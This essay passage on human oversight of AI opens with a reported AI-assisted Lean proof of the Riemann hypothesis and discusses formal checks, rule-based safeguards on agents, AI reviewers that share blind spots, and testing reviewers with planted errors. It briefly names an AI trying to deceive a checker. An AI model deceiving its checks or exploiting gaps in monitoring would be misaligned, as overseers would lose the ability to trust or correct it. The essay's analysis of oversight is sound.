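In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At ten seconds a line, one person would need almost 24 working years to read it. The Lean community certified it the next day after several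 independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean can approve proofs at enormous volume without rubber-stamping them. Its kernel, a fairly small program, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel applies those rules in the same way to every line, no matter how many sound lines came before, how close a deadline is, or whether the author is a famous mathematician or an AI trying to deceive. The pressures in the early writers' argument therefore do not affect it.

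People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. If somebody defined a term wrongly, the kernel would certify a valid proof of a different statement. They also have to trust the kernel, which is why independent checks matter. But Lean replaces a review of the proof, which nobody could do, with a review of the statement and its definitions. These are tiny beside the proof, so many experts can read them slowly and check them well.

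Proof checking works because mathematicians can state exactly what a correct proof is. Checking a proof is mechanical, even if finding it takes more than a century and a half. Explanations helped people when checking took less effort than doing the task, and proofs are an extreme case of this.

Parts of ordinary oversight work the same way. A program can verify, for every action, that an agent deletes nothing outside one folder, that a payment goes to an approved account, or that a dose is below a fixed limit. People then need to review only the rule. Where such a rule can prevent the worst outcomes, it is probably a better safeguard than a tired person approving each action.

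But no such rule can establish that an action is wise. Suppose an AI adviser proposes that a company buy a competitor. Software can confirm that the price is within budget and the arithmetic is correct. Whether the purchase is a good idea depends on how customers, staff and regulators will react, and on what the owners want the company to become. The owners could not write all of this down in advance, and they may not know what they want until they see what they would have to give up.

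A formal check also depends on the data it is given. The database listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a program that tested whether each target was on the list of military sites would have passed the school, unless someone had added a rule against old records. And a system can follow all its rules and still do harm, as Wiener's bottle factory did by carrying out its program for maximum output.

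Whoever writes the rules gains authority over every case the rules cover, as the officials in Warsaw did with their points table. That can be an improvement, since the rules are open to inspection and a few people can take their time examining them. But a mistake in a rule affects every case it covers, and nobody later in the process is looking for it.

A second AI model can assess matters that no formal rule captures, as the automatic reviewers for coding agents do. But its judgment can be wrong, and a model that shares the first one's training may miss the same errors. Somebody still has to measure how often it is wrong, which again requires planted errors and people who can recognise a bad decision.

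As machines do more of the checking, people have fewer approvals to give, but the ones left are the hardest. Bainbridge noticed the same of the tasks that designers of industrial plants could not automate. It is also hardest to tell whether human review is working for these remaining approvals. A tester can plant a wrong dose among a hundred prescriptions and count how many reviewers notice, but has no known correct answer for judging a reviewer's decision on a merger.
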